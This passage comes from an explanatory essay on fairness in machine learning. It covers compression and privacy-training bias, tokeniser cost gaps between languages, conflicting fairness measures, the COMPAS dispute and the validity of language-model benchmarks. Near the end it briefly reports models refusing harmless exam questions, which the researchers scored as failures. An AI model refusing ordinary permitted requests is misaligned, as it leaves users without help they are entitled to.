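The researchers emphasise that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. But the men's rate started so low that this rise was half a percentage point, and the pruned model still made three times as many false positives for women. False negatives, where the model missed blond hair, increased more among women, and total errors grew by almost the same proportion for both sexes. The evidence is stronger for age, where the gap in total errors between people labelled young and everyone else grew from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points while overall accuracy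 barely moved.

Quantisation was gentler. With 8-bit numbers the network was still 94.65% accurate, although Hooker and colleagues report that errors grew unevenly there as well.

Some of the damage from pruning seems repairable. The survey *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which even gradual pruning increased bias. Distillation, which further trained the small network to imitate the full one, removed part of the increase. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) proposes ways to identify the images on which a pruned network is likely to give biased answers, and reports that using these methods can significantly reduce the bias. These studies used image networks that are tiny by today's standards (the one in the hair experiment has about 11 million parameters), so they are weak evidence about compressed chatbots.

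### Training with a privacy guarantee

A trained model can leak details of the records it learned from. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the result. Developers usually obtain it by changing the training procedure.

At each step of ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the adjustment to the model that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the model accordingly. Private training first clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a limit S, and then adds random noise:

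average = (1/b) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, S/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where b is the number of examples in the batch, gᵢ is the gradient for example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. Once a model has learned the common cases, their gradients are short, and clipping takes little from them. Rare cases still produce large errors and long gradients, so they lose the most. There are also few of them in each batch to outweigh the noise.

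Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the 8s in the training data to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit, so a batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit.

| Training | Accuracy on 8, the rare digit | Accuracy on 2, a common digit |
|---|---|---|
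| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, so most of the harm came from combining them. With both, the average gradient at the end of training still had a length of 110 for the 8s and 11 for the common digits, while the clipping limit was 1. An 8 therefore kept roughly 1% of its intended influence and a common digit about 9%. Training longer weakened the privacy guarantee without closing the gap.

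Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a network to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces, but those photographs came from a different collection, so something other than skin colour may have contributed. They found a similar loss for tweets in African-American English, but they had simplified that task by adding to most tweets an emoji that indicated the tweet's dialect and sentiment. They did this to speed up training, because the private model was still less accurate than the ordinary one after two days. The digit results are clearer evidence of how the mechanism works, while the face and tweet results suggest that it can affect people.

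The size of the loss depends on the settings. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that a lower clipping limit delays the harm, because the same level of privacy then needs less noise. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) traces the problem to clipping that changes the direction of the overall adjustment as well as its size. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) proposes a version that adjusts each group's contribution according to how much that group loses from clipping. The developer must know each record's group to use this version, which is a drawback when the purpose is to protect people's privacy.

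A more recent study of a language model seems to contradict these findings on one test, but its other results are less clear. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with two similar models trained without it. One test used pairs of sentences about occupations that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. VaultGemma preferred the stereotypical sentence 50.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference, compared with 58.8% and 62.1% for the other two models. The results were mixed when the models wrote text freely. On multiple-choice questions and predictions about income or credit, the models often did little better than guessing, so those tests provided almost no evidence about bias.

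The contradiction disappears if the two studies measured different things. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) covers 415 papers and finds that researchers often confuse uneven performance across groups with predictions that depend on group membership. Private training could plausibly weaken a learned stereotype while making a model worse at understanding a minority dialect. However, Tenorio and colleagues didn't test dialects, and they studied only one privately trained model, which neither of the ordinary models matched in both size and family.

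### Tokenisers

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into units called tokens. The usual method builds a fixed vocabulary by repeatedly merging the sequences of characters that most often occur together in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word becomes one token, while a word in a rarer language breaks into many. Companies charge by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. The ratio

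premium = tokens needed in a language / tokens needed for the same content in English

therefore affects what people pay and how much text they can use.

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) compared how many tokens the same content needs in different languages, using 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. With the tokeniser that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used, Italian needed 1.6 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3 times as many, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times as many. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens. Splitting all text into single bytes doesn't remove the disparity, because computers use more bytes to encode some scripts than others. Petrov and colleagues found that Burmese and Tibetan need over four times as many bytes as Chinese for the same content. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues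 (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, tested OpenAI's model in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for worse results, though the worse results may also be due to a shortage of training text in those languages.

Newer tokenisers are better, but not for everyone. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared OpenAI's 2023 tokeniser with its 2024 successor, which the company's GPT-5 models also use, on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

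| Language | Premium in 2023 | Premium in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| Yorùbá | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |

Hindi's premium fell almost to the level of the European languages, while Amharic still needs nearly seven times as many tokens as English. The premium also depends somewhat on the type of text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) examined programming lessons that mix ordinary language with code and English error names, and found a premium of 2.37 for Yorùbá with the newer tokeniser.

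*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found large differences between companies' tokenisers. Khmer had a premium of 2.43 with the tokeniser for Google's Gemma 3 and 14.32 with Mistral's. The median language's premium over English was between 1.69 and 2.15 on each tokeniser that Serval tested in full. The premium can also understate the difference in what people pay. For example, Google doubles the price per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of a long task that resends its whole history at every turn, a French user reaches that limit at turn 29 and an English user at turn 41. The French user's total bill is normally 41% higher than the English user's, but at one point it is 112% higher.

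Some of the premium comes from the languages themselves, since Serval's French texts had 18% more characters than the English originals. To see how much depends on design, Serval trained small tokenisers with a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and varied the share of French in the sample text. Raising the share from zero to a quarter reduced the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further to three quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens and increased English tokens by 3.8%. Both sides of the 2020 dispute could cite this result in support, because adding French text changes the data, while the limited vocabulary makes the languages compete for space.

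Câmara and Serval both work for companies that are developing their own tokenisers. That is a good reason to be sceptical of their proposed remedies, but a weaker reason to doubt their counts, most of which anyone can check with public software.

### Searching for a fairer architecture

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023), Samuel Dooley and colleagues tested something close to LeCun's claim about network types. They used a program to search through combinations of network structure and training settings for face-recognition models that were accurate and performed evenly across groups. On two widely used face datasets, the best models it found were more accurate and fairer than other leading architectures, and than the same kinds of network with existing bias corrections. The advantage also held on other datasets and for traits the search hadn't targeted.

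Those transfer tests matter because a search through many candidates can find a model that looks fair on one dataset by luck. Dooley and colleagues overstate their finding when they call bias inherent to architectures, since their program also changed the training settings, and a network has no error rates until someone trains and tests it on particular faces. But the results count against LeCun's view that the choice of network is harmless, because on the same data some designs gave smaller gaps between groups with no loss of accuracy.

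### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training the same architecture twice can produce two different models. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate overall but treat individuals or groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity.

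In a yes-or-no task, two models disagree about a case exactly when one of them is wrong. If a share e₁ of the first model's answers are wrong, a share e₂ of the second's, and both are wrong on a share s, the share of cases on which they disagree is

D = e₁ + e₂ − 2s.

The invented lender's model made 15 errors on 100 past applicants. Suppose the lender retrains it with a new random seed, and the second model also makes 15 errors, nine of them on the same people. Both models are 85% accurate, but they disagree about 15 + 15 − 18 = 12 applicants, and each is right about six of them. If the first model makes five of its errors in the first ethnic group and ten in the second, while the second model makes nine and six, replacing the first model with the second moves four errors from the second group to the first.

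In the hair-colour experiment, for example, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 full networks and 30 with 30% of their connections removed. Average accuracy was 94.73% for the full networks and 94.75% for the pruned ones, but the majority prediction changed on 555 images. Accuracy on those images was about 50%, as expected when two equally good models disagree. Many were probably borderline cases, and some predictions might have changed if the researchers had trained another 30 full networks instead.

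Language models can differ in ways that an accuracy score wouldn't reveal. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which the researcher Rickman swapped the gendered words in 617 real long-term care records and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk plainly when the patient was a man, but recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety when the patient was a woman. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. The two companies trained their models on different data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of architecture. But a care service's choice between these models still affects how its summaries describe women, even if the service doesn't know it.

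If one of the lender's two models refuses an applicant and the other accepts them, the lender can't say that accuracy required the refusal. It needs some other reason for using the model that refused them. It could choose the model with the smaller gap between groups, send disputed cases to a loan officer, or keep whichever model it trained first. The last option is common, probably because it takes no thought.

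### Who chose the trade-off

Experiments have firmly established that design can cause unequal performance. When researchers kept the data and the target the same but changed the training method or the size of the network, the gaps between groups changed too. Error rates alone cannot prove the further claim that a design embodies a norm, such as the judgement that errors about some people matter less, because that also depends on who chose the design, what else they could have chosen and what they knew.

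Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, for whom recklessness is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk and negligence is being unaware of a risk one should have known about. An engineer who used private training on a face classifier in 2017 had little reason to expect that accuracy would fall most for darker-skinned people. A warning was published in 2019, so an engineer who doesn't check now is arguably negligent. One who checks and accepts the loss of accuracy has made a value judgement, which may be defensible, since people in a small minority can have the most to fear from a leak.

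Developers have less reason to be unaware of bias in a tokeniser. They choose the sample text and the vocabulary size, and can count the tokens in a translated document within minutes. A company that released a tokeniser today with a premium of seven for Amharic would know, or could easily find out, how much more Amharic speakers would pay. It might still argue that giving Amharic a larger share of the vocabulary would raise costs for many more people. That is a real argument about fairness, and the company would have to make it openly.

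Engineers who accept the default seed haven't chosen which borrowers to refuse, but Stinson's argument doesn't depend on such a choice. Drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, Stinson argues that maximising average accuracy is political because it fits so well with putting the majority's needs first, whatever the engineers intended. That is a reason to change the practice, but a weaker reason to blame the engineers, at least until someone shows them an equally accurate model that refuses different people.

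## Fairness measures, accuracy scores and benchmarks

If a lender has two equally accurate models that reject different applicants, it can't use accuracy to choose between them. It could use a fairness measure, a formula that compares a system's results across groups. But researchers have proposed many of these, and a model can do well on one and badly on another, so whoever picks the measure has a large influence on whether the model counts as fair.

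### Equal selection, equal errors and calibration

The hypothetical lender once scored 100 applicants by which side of town they lived on and refused everyone on the east side. The table describes those decisions in four ways.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants it refused | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Good payers it refused (false positive rate) | 28 of 37 (76%) | 7 of 43 (16%) |
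| Defaulters it approved (false negative rate) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Refused applicants who defaulted (precision) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

A system has equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, when it selects the same share of every group. This lender fails that test. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, explain that anyone who enforces this measure assumes the groups deserve the outcome equally on average, whatever their members would go on to do. One might believe that about loans if the first group defaults more only because employers have long underpaid it. When base rates differ, though, even a model that predicts every default correctly fails this measure. Here, it would refuse 26% of the first group and 14% of the second.

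Equal error rates, or equalised odds, means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. On this view, people who behave the same way deserve the same treatment, so a good payer should face the same risk of wrongful refusal in either group. At this lender, that risk is nearly five times as high in the first group.

Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, and the lender's scores meet this standard. Calibration reflects the view that people who pose the same risk deserve the same treatment. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) adds a practical reason for it. If a score of 0.3 went with different default rates in the two groups, a loan officer would have an incentive to treat applicants with that score differently according to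 their group.

Predictive parity, which is closely related to calibration, means equal precision in every group. The lender's model also meets this standard, but only because it gives just two scores. If it gave more, one group's scores might cluster just above the threshold and the other's far above it, and precision would then differ even though every score was calibrated.

### Why the measures conflict

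Researchers noticed in the 1960s and 1970s that definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests could contradict each other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that shows why. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write PPV for precision and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. The model correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) people. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by N(1 − p), the number who don't have the outcome, gives

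FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 93 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
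| False positive rate | 46.7% | 11.7% |

The model has the same precision and false negative rate in both groups, but people without the outcome are four times as likely to get a false positive in one group as in the other. A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to let precision or false negative rates differ.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score for people without the outcome is also the same in both groups. No method can meet all three unless the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

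The proof is short, and this version follows the argument of Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Let m₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ the average score of everyone else, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so in each group

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Subtracting the equation for group b from the one for group a gives

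p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b)(m₁ − m₀).

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can even come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the special cases. Their result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's risk estimates as much as to a computer's.

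Matsui Smola and Smola argue more broadly that no finite checklist of fairness measures can certify a model as fair. Many measures compare the average of some quantity in two groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, some quantity not on the checklist will have different averages, however long the checklist is. This is correct, but it counts every difference between groups as a potential violation, including ones that nobody would object to. Their theorem is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but a weaker reason to think that a model which passes a well-chosen checklist treats anyone badly.

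Both impossibility results also assume that people don't change their behaviour in response to the algorithm. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that a system can then have equal error rates and equal precision, but only by giving members of different groups different rewards or penalties for the same classification. For example, a lender might have to charge one group more than the other for the same rating.

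### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs followed a public argument about COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool's developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk. The reporters counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. The table uses the counts for 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

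| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because, among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both races. Other defenders noted that the tool's scores were calibrated. Chouldechova checked these claims on the same data and found them all roughly correct. Because the rate of new arrests was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's.

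The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the base rates matter. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for black defendants as for white defendants, its false positive rate for black defendants would still have been 38%. By this estimate, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. To lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the white defendants' level without changing precision, the tool would have had to miss around 70% of the black defendants who were later arrested again.

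None of this helps a defendant with a false alarm against his name. Chouldechova works out what happens if a court gives longer sentences to people with higher-risk ratings. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is

(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

If a higher-risk rating added a year to a sentence, black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. This is hypothetical, since Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Age, sex, past offences and the current charge explain only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting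 for these factors.

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, that a score means the same thing for each group, also works less well for sex than for race. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating, so by Northpointe's own standard the tool overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* explains that Wisconsin has adopted risk tools that take account of sex to avoid overstating women's risk.

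Many later fairness studies reuse ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in how the reporters assembled their two-year datasets, so the exact figures need some caution. The conflict doesn't depend on those figures, because any real difference in base rates would produce it.

### What the decision does to people

One way to avoid this argument is to ask who ends up better or worse off instead of comparing rates. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, criticise common fairness measures from roughly this position, but accept that it leaves hard questions about whose welfare counts and how to weigh the distant future. Baumann similarly objects that the standard measures capture how evenly a system distributes favourable decisions, not the effects of those decisions.

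Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate the difference with diabetes screening. They estimated the risk of diabetes for about 18,000 Americans from a national health survey. Earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%, and that below this the cost and trouble outweigh the benefit. If doctors applied that threshold to everyone, they would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. They would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. The policy therefore produces neither equal selection rates nor equal error rates.

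| Policy | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone who is likely to benefit | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | About 1% | About 2.5% |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Either kind of equality makes some members of both groups worse off. White patients with a risk of 1.2% would have a needless test, and Asian patients with a risk of 2% would miss a worthwhile one. Leaving race out of the model also does harm, because nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening and about 9% of white patients would have a needless one.

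This is a strong argument for screening, because the test is for the patient's own benefit and there are enough tests for everyone. The argument is less decisive when a budget is limited. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court. Its black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the money wherever it prevents the most missed appearances gets 730 more people to court, but only about 30% of the rides go to black residents. Giving them half of the rides gets 710 more people to court. The choice depends on whether the city values the more even split enough to accept 20 more missed appearances, and the researchers say there is no single correct answer.

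The argument is weaker still when the decision is meant to restrain people. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, imagines a risk tool that makes no mistakes. It would be calibrated and have equal error rates, yet courts that followed it would jail a larger share of black defendants, because discrimination has left black Americans in conditions that lead to more crime. Green argues that the conflict between measures is troubling only because groups have unequal base rates for unjust reasons and the court then punishes people for being high risk.

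Green therefore proposes changing social conditions and how courts respond to high scores. Better schooling, welfare and housing could narrow the difference in base rates. Courts could also do less harm to people with high scores by jailing fewer of them or by offering help. Green cites places that stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending. The rides to court are an example of help. If a high score led to a free ride, a false positive would cost the city a fare but would not harm the defendant.

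The formula would still hold. If there were too few rides for everyone, a false negative would be the more serious error, because it would leave someone without help they needed. A judge who has to rule on a dangerous defendant tomorrow also can't wait for better schools. Green's reply makes the choice between measures matter less in many cases, which is a considerable gain, but some decisions will still hurt people, and somebody will have to choose how to distribute the errors.

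### When a fairness measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are especially prone to this, because they are crude versions of complicated moral ideas.

Suppose a regulator requires the hypothetical lender to have equal approval rates. The lender now approves 10 of the 50 applicants in the first group and 40 of the 50 in the second. It could approve 30 more first-group applicants from the east side of town, about nine of whom would default. Weerts and colleagues point out that a loan harms a borrower who can't repay it, so the correction would harm those nine. Or the lender could refuse 30 more second-group applicants from the west side, 27 of whom would have repaid. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 20%, and nobody in the first group would have gained. Philosophers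 call this levelling down. Both policies satisfy the regulator, and neither uses applicants' payment histories.

A team can also mislead itself by measuring fairness on data it has altered. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that both groups had the same base rate. The usual measures then suggested that the groups had reached parity, but data from an audit study, which compares how employers treat similar applicants from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%. The measures were calculated from the resampled records, so they couldn't reveal what was wrong with those records.

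### Averages and faulty answer keys

Many teams report accuracy without any fairness measure, which can hide differences in how a tool treats different groups. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants. Another common score, the chance that a tool correctly ranks two people by risk, was 62.3% among black defendants and 62.5% among white defendants. Yet the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for one race as for the other. Neither score revealed much of this gap, because extra false alarms in one group balanced extra missed cases in the other.

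Accuracy is particularly uninformative when the outcome is rare. In the sample that ProPublica used to study violent reoffending, 652 of 4,020 people had a new violent offence. A tool that predicted no violent reoffending for anyone would have been right 84% of the time but would have identified none of those 652 people.

An average can also hide a whole group. Suppose 95% of the lender's test cases live in cities and 5% are farmers. One model is 92% accurate for both. Another is 94% accurate for city people and 64% for farmers. The overall accuracy of the second model is

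0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 64% = 92.5%,

so a team that picks the higher average will choose it. The average weights people by how often they appear in the test set, which may be an accident of how somebody collected it.

Reporting results for each group separately solves this problem for the groups on the list. It can miss others, such as older women farmers, and Matsui Smola and Smola cite earlier work showing that checking a few subgroups can overlook unfairness in the rest. But with enough subgroups, some will contain too few people for a reliable figure.

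Finally, a test set usually shares the faults of the training labels, as with hospital costs. Chouldechova warns that using arrests as a stand-in for crime could mislead the whole COMPAS debate in this way. She cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no new arrest probably did reoffend.

Suppose 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily. A perfect tool flags all 800 reoffenders and nobody else. The table shows how the tool would appear to perform if someone judged it by arrests.

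| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 400 | 400 |
| Arrested | 200 | 100 |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 25% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 200 of 800 (25%) | 300 of 900 (33%) |

A tool that predicted crime perfectly would appear inaccurate when judged against arrest records, and unfair to the people whom the police watch least. Raising the threshold for that group to correct the apparent unfairness would create a real disparity. Some developers try to avoid the problem by predicting only arrests for violent crime. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, researchers believe that these records are less distorted, though nobody has a full count of the crimes to check this against.

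### Benchmarks for language models

A lender can test its model on loans, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has no single task to test and relies on benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models. Whoever writes it decides which abilities count as progress, and developers then have a reason to work on those abilities.

In the early 2020s, AI researchers often treated high scores on a few famous benchmarks as steps towards general intelligence. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objected that this interpretation lacked construct validity, because a small collection of tests couldn't represent general ability. The models of that time are long obsolete, but the objection applies to any test named for a broader ability than its items measure.

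Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked whether later benchmarks did better. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
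| Definitions that experts would dispute, out of those given | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Benchmarks that score at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Papers that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Papers that give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The 16% is probably the most worrying figure for anyone choosing between models, because a one-point lead may be luck if nobody has estimated the uncertainty. Some of the other problems are harder to spot. Exact matching can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its format, so the score also depends on how well the model follows instructions. Benchmarks that reuse questions from human exams also inherit choices made for the exams' purposes. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use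 numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52 on 46 papers). The review records what the papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its creators offered no evidence of its validity.

One way to get such evidence is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together and be distinguishable from scores for other abilities. This check is sensible, but it misses any gap that all the tests share. Scores on a set of mathematics benchmarks written entirely in English could agree perfectly without showing how well a model does mathematics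 for someone who asks in Amharic.

### One exam, several scoring rules

The scoring rule can change the result a great deal even when the questions stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same reasoning. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

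Let c be the number of correct answers out of six, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one draws four of the six answers at random, then

chance that at least one is correct = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4),

chance that all four are correct = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4).

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts scores 83% on a single try. If we draw four of those attempts, it scores 100% when one correct answer is enough and 33% when all four must be correct. The strictest rule multiplies this last score across the four questions in a family, so all 16 answers must be correct.

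| Scoring rule | Top five models | What it assumes about use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% | Someone asks once and takes the answer, and each mistake does about the same harm |
| Correct at least once in four tries | 97% to 98% | Someone can recognise the correct answer, as when a computer checks a proof |
| Correct on all four tries | 94% to 98% | The same request runs repeatedly and nobody checks the results |
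| Correct on all 16 tries across a family | 81% to 92%, average 86% | Requests vary slightly, nobody checks, and one mistake spoils the job |

The choice of rule can also affect which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores slightly higher than its GPT-6.2 Astra if one correct answer in four is enough (98.4% against 97.9%, well within the margin of error). On the strictest rule, Astra leads by 92.4% to 86.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strictest rule.

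Part of this drop comes simply from requiring every try to be correct. Astra's average is 97.8%, and a model with that chance of success on each independent try would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Astra does much better than that because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest rule came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Users can learn to avoid the questions a model always gets wrong, but they can't avoid occasional mistakes this way.

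Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of older models had got it wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped the family if fewer than three succeeded. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try, and people weren't tested 16 times on each question as the models were. People and models did find different kinds of question hard. Before the researchers removed any questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models found the visual questions hardest.

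The overall score is therefore another average that hides differences between groups. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 68.9% on the strictest rule, but this combines 93.3% on mathematical and procedural questions with 47.9% on visual ones. The overall figure would give a blind person who wants a model to describe photographs much too high an estimate of its accuracy, and an accountant much too low an estimate.

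The researchers also counted refusals as failures because they thought a model shouldn't refuse such harmless questions, and this lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The rule is reasonable for this exam, but it gives a refusal and a confident wrong answer the same mark. A hospital might much prefer the refusal, because a nurse who gets no answer will look at the picture herself.

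## Whether technical choices must carry value judgements

Measurement cannot determine whether a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer. Many engineers would accept this about a scoring rule and still regard most of their work as neutral, while some critics say that every technical choice is political. The argument often remains unresolved because people confuse three different claims. Suppose the invented lender counts anyone who goes ninety days without paying as a defaulter, instead of only people whose debts it writes off. Some fruit pickers who fall behind every winter and then repay in full would now count as defaulters.

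| Claim about the choice | At the lender | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| It has an effect that matters to people | The lender refuses more fruit pickers | A comparison of its decisions under both definitions |
| It assumes a value | Paying late is bad enough to treat like not paying | An argument that nobody could justify the choice without such a premise |
| It is unfair | The fruit pickers lose loans on unreasonable grounds | A moral argument about what the lender owes them |

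A technical choice can affect people without carrying a value judgement. For example, a random seed can determine which of two borderline applicants gets a loan. When a choice does carry a value judgement, it may not wrong anyone. A hospital that tests everybody with a 10% chance of a serious illness assumes that a missed case is worse than a needless test, and few patients would object.

Engineers often make choices without thinking about values, so the claim about assumptions needs care. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between a person's motives for an action and the reasons that would justify it. In Ward's example, a politician votes to expand health benefits for old people because he owns a nursing home company, but defends his vote by pointing to inequalities in healthcare. A data scientist may have picked ninety days because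 the database had a column for it, but defending that choice to a fruit picker would still require some view about how bad it is to pay late.

### How sure is sure enough

The best-known argument that technical work requires value judgements concerns science in general. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses, which he thought no scientist could avoid doing. He did not rely on the fact that scientists choose which problems to study and have ordinary human prejudices, because a critic can reply that the choice of problem comes before the science starts and that a good scientist keeps prejudice out of the work.

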